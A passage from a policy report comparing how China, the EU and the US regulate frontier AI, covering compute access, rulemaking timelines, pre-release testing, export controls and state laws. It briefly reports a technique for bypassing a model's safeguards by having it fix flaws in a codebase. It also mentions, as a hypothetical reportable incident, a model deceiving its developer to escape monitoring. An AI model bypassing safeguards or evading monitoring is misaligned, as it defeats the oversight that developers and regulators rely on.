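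Unpublished Chinese guidance reportedly requires state-funded computing centres to use Chinese AI chips, but no EU rule in force imposes a similar requirement for European chips. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Europe has no large maker of advanced AI chips to protect, so allowing foreign chips does little harm to its industry, but it leaves European laboratories dependent on American suppliers.

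Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a national supercomputer isn't equivalent to a private training cluster, and that its peak speed doesn't show who can use it. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of JUPITER for about 80 days, assuming about 2 petaflops of eight-bit calculation per processor and the optimistic 30 per cent utilisation used earlier for Huawei's chips. A supercomputer that serves many scientific projects can't give one company that much time. Like China's compute vouchers, the scheme mostly helps smaller developers.

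In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would be large enough to train frontier models, so decisions about access to them would matter much more than access to smaller facilities.

### How each side makes its rules

China usually writes detailed AI rules faster than the EU passes statutes, but the difference is smaller for amendments.

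| Rule | First public draft | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| China's measures on human-like services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |

The AI Act also entered into force well before most of its rules were due to apply. If the dates hold, the first high-risk duties will apply almost seven years after the first draft. The Chinese measures bound companies as soon as they took effect.

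Outsiders can follow much of an EU statute's path to adoption, as the Omnibus shows. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then adopted public positions and added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission hadn't proposed. They reached the final compromise in closed talks on 6 May, and member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The adopted text explains the main changes in 47 numbered recitals.

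Chinese regulators also publish drafts, invite comments and often issue an official Q&A with the final rule. But the Cybersecurity Law's AI article was added to the bill after the public consultations had ended, and window guidance involves none of these steps. EU rulemaking also has a less visible stage, the drafting of technical standards. The University of Turku article reports criticism that this process is opaque and that large technology companies may dominate it. Chinese developers have a similar opportunity to influence standards, since several helped write the filing standard their models must pass.

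The EU and China differ more in the role of their courts. A provider fined by the Commission can ask the Court of Justice of the EU to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same court makes the final interpretation of the AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) acknowledged when it consulted on its guidelines, so a company could also challenge the one-third criterion in a dispute. Before a fine, the provider can see the case file and answer the preliminary findings in writing. Chinese companies can sue over an administrative penalty, but a Chinese court can't annul the departmental rule on which the penalty is based.

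These procedures don't guarantee that EU companies get guidance in time. The ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The Commission's guidelines on applying it were still in draft that day and open for comment until 8 January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

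## Comparison with the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute either. Prabhakar and colleagues find that much of the federal approach consists of executive policy and existing agency powers, while many of the binding rules come from state law. For frontier models, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements and export law. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, but in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline within hours.

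### Voluntary access before release

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created the closest American counterpart to China's filing procedure. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies had 60 days to design a framework that lets a developer:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
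- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with officials to choose those partners, which use their early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The public can't see the tests or the threshold. China's filing tests use a published list of 31 risks but, unlike the American benchmark, they don't measure whether a model can attack a network.

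The American review also covers only developers that volunteer. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. An earlier draft of the order would have asked for access up to 90 days before public release, but industry representatives argued that this would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The Chinese review has no time limit, which makes it harder for companies to plan but gives officials as long as they need.

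Some developers had already agreed to early access. EY notes that on 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several leading companies. Older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had the same purpose, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they didn't provide for publishing information about the tests.

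The new framework is no more open. The White House said it had met its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies that week, while smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

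On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). They accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but argue that rules shown only to the largest companies could help those companies keep their lead. Alibaba helped to write China's filing standard, but start-ups can at least read the same text.

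OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages in mid-2026. A company following the order would launch a model this way, giving access first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to the general public. But companies also stage launches for their own safety or capacity reasons, so the staging alone is weak evidence that the order changed OpenAI's plans.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

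Ten days after the order, the federal government used a much stronger power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive on 12 June requiring it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

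CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it couldn't quickly establish each user's nationality. The suspension lasted about 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

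Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't check its account against the evidence the government relied on.

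The order of 2 June didn't prevent any of this, because its clause against mandatory licensing limits only what that section authorises and doesn't change export law. Voluntary testing didn't protect Anthropic either. The company says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

The American directive also went further than China's proposed export controls by cutting off people who only sent questions to Anthropic's servers and never received the weights. Announcement 48 would leave API and app access open to foreign customers.

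Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". China's filing procedure would meet only part of that test, because its standards are public but its reviews are not.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

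The accord has four layers, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe:

- controls during training and deployment that cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes faults;
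- an outside auditor that assesses the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes the company act on them.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies set themselves deadlines of 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor, and 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will only "aim to" meet by 31 January.

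As written, the accord covers dangers that China's filing tests leave out, and it applies during training, before the Chinese filing rules do. But it has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might bring a deception case against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it. Baker Botts reports that the FTC has already opened an investigation into several AI companies under its existing powers. A company that openly left the accord would be harder to penalise.

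### How 10²⁶ FLOP became a legal threshold

The compute threshold in China's draft export controls began in American policy and has since served several purposes.

| Instrument | What a model above 10²⁶ FLOP triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
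| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Export licence for unpublished weights | Dropped in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Public safety reports and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Federal duties on developers | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| China's Announcement 48, October 2026 | Export licence for unpublished core technology | Draft |

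The order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) set its reporting threshold above the estimated training compute of any model then released. Companies planning to train a model above the threshold had to tell the government. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit calculation takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, ten times the number of cards in China's proposed control on cluster technology.

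The diffusion rule resembled Announcement 48 more closely. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of a large closed model to most countries, but it would not have covered published weights. China is therefore proposing a version of a control that the US government abandoned, and adding tests for a model's size and ranking.

Most American frontier rules don't currently apply to Chinese developers, because their released models fall below the threshold. Alibaba's largest Qwen model is big enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties, but it wouldn't bring Alibaba under SB 53, even if many Californians used it.

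### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 was the first American law aimed specifically at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines a large developer in nearly the same way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China's filing and cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers | Providers of public generative AI services, whatever the model's size |
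| Before release | Publication of a report on the model | Publication of safety information | Safety tests and a completed filing |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 4 hours for a relatively serious cybersecurity incident |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million), with closure of the service possible in content cases |

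The fines are similar in size, and all are small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The main difference from China is that neither state can block a model's release. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined for not following it, but the developer decides what the plan contains.

SB 53 also covers internal use, which China's filing procedure exempts. It requires large developers to regularly send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

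Under the California law, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would have to fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

Under California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify models, and developers with a certificate would gain a defence in some lawsuits. The bill would encourage outside testing but, unlike China's filing rules, would not require it before release.

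### Federal attempts to override the states

No federal statute had displaced these state laws by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 then set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put states with "onerous" ones at risk of losing some federal funding (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*). The order can't repeal a state law.

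In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute. Under its plan, states would keep their powers over consumer protection and procurement but couldn't regulate how companies develop models, according to the University of Turku article. In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, disputes that either the president or the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

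Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original in court. In Utah, a bill with the 10²⁶ threshold had passed a House committee without dissent when the White House wrote to a Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

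The FRONTIER Act is the leading attempt to settle by statute how far states can regulate AI developers. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those duties are the core of SB 53. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let states keep stricter laws. Her version has better prospects because her party won majorities in both houses that month. However, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes.

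Supporters of a single federal rule reasonably complain about costs. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that conflicting state requirements fall hardest on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument applies better to general rules on chatbots and age checks than to frontier laws, whose heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections. That would give companies one standard while keeping the protections that states have already passed.

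### Building a model into a product

The United States does not generally require companies to register AI apps. The travel company from the earlier example could download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and offer a trip planner to the American public without telling any regulator. It would still have to follow consumer protection and privacy law, and some states have their own rules for chatbots.

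Federal restrictions on building AI models into products depend more on where the technology comes from and where a company uses it. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the sale of new passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, and with certain hardware from model year 2030. It covers the systems that connect a car to outside networks and the software that drives it automatically. The rule clearly covers a Chinese company's self-driving model, but it may not cover a voice assistant that only answers questions, even if the assistant uses Qwen, as the one in BMW's Chinese-built cars does.

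Texas, New York and other states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in early 2025. Congress later used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to keep DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems. These bans don't stop private companies from using the same models.

China's rules are stricter for ordinary products. A Chinese app can't offer the public a foreign model that lacks a filing, whatever the app does. An American shop may run its customer service on DeepSeek's weights, because US rules on a model's origin cover only particular sectors. Chinese regulators therefore have a record of which model is in a product, while American regulators have to find out after a complaint or an accident.

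### Chips at home and abroad

American laboratories buy or rent computing power mainly through private contracts, and the federal government doesn't tell them which domestic chips to choose. Its strongest controls are on exports, including the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

Export licences give US officials as much discretion as import approvals give Beijing. Licensing records released on 19 November by the chair of a House committee show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Lau and colleagues report that these included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that none had shipped by then.

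Washington therefore decided privately how many chips particular companies could have, as Beijing reportedly did with its limits on the H200. The American figures became public because a legislator released the records, while the Chinese ones came from unnamed sources.

American policy could also change again soon. Lawmakers were trying to add chip controls to the year-end defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

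### Is China's system more predictable?

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming* (2026) claims in its full headline that China's "release gate is already built". The argument in China's favour is that it publishes the conditions for release in advance, while Washington decides case by case. This is largely right for public chatbots, since a Chinese developer can read the list of risks, the number of test questions and the pass rates before it starts. Anthropic, by contrast, learned of its model's suspension from a letter that took effect the same day.

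Even for chatbots, the claim is weaker after a laboratory applies, because provinces handle applications differently and the review is open-ended. A laboratory that knows what the standard requires therefore still does not know when it can launch its product.

China's reported limits on buying Nvidia's chips rest largely on window guidance, meaning informal instructions from officials to companies. The American rules on renting chips abroad set a numerical threshold and a deadline for existing contracts, and they give an address for comments. A Chinese laboratory could plan around the American rules more easily than around its own government's import policy, which changed from chip to chip.

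The contrast also leaves out the American states. California's SB 53 is public, applies a fixed threshold and gives developers more notice than the CAC gives about how long a review will take. The federal government is the unpredictable part of the American system, including in how it has treated the states' laws.

Companies usually have a better chance of challenging a rule in the United States than in China. xAI sued over Colorado's law before any court had applied it, but a Chinese company can't sue over a departmental rule in this way. US export controls are harder to challenge because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary administrative review. A developer in Anthropic's position could still argue that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit might take longer than the suspension. A company that receives window guidance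 in China may have no document to show a court.

Both governments act fastest through their least transparent tools. The Commerce Department's letter and a spoken instruction from the CAC can each take effect within a day. China is quicker at writing binding national rules. Its measures on generative AI took four months from draft to entry into force, while California's SB 53, which is only a state law, took about nine months from introduction to signature and another three to take effect.
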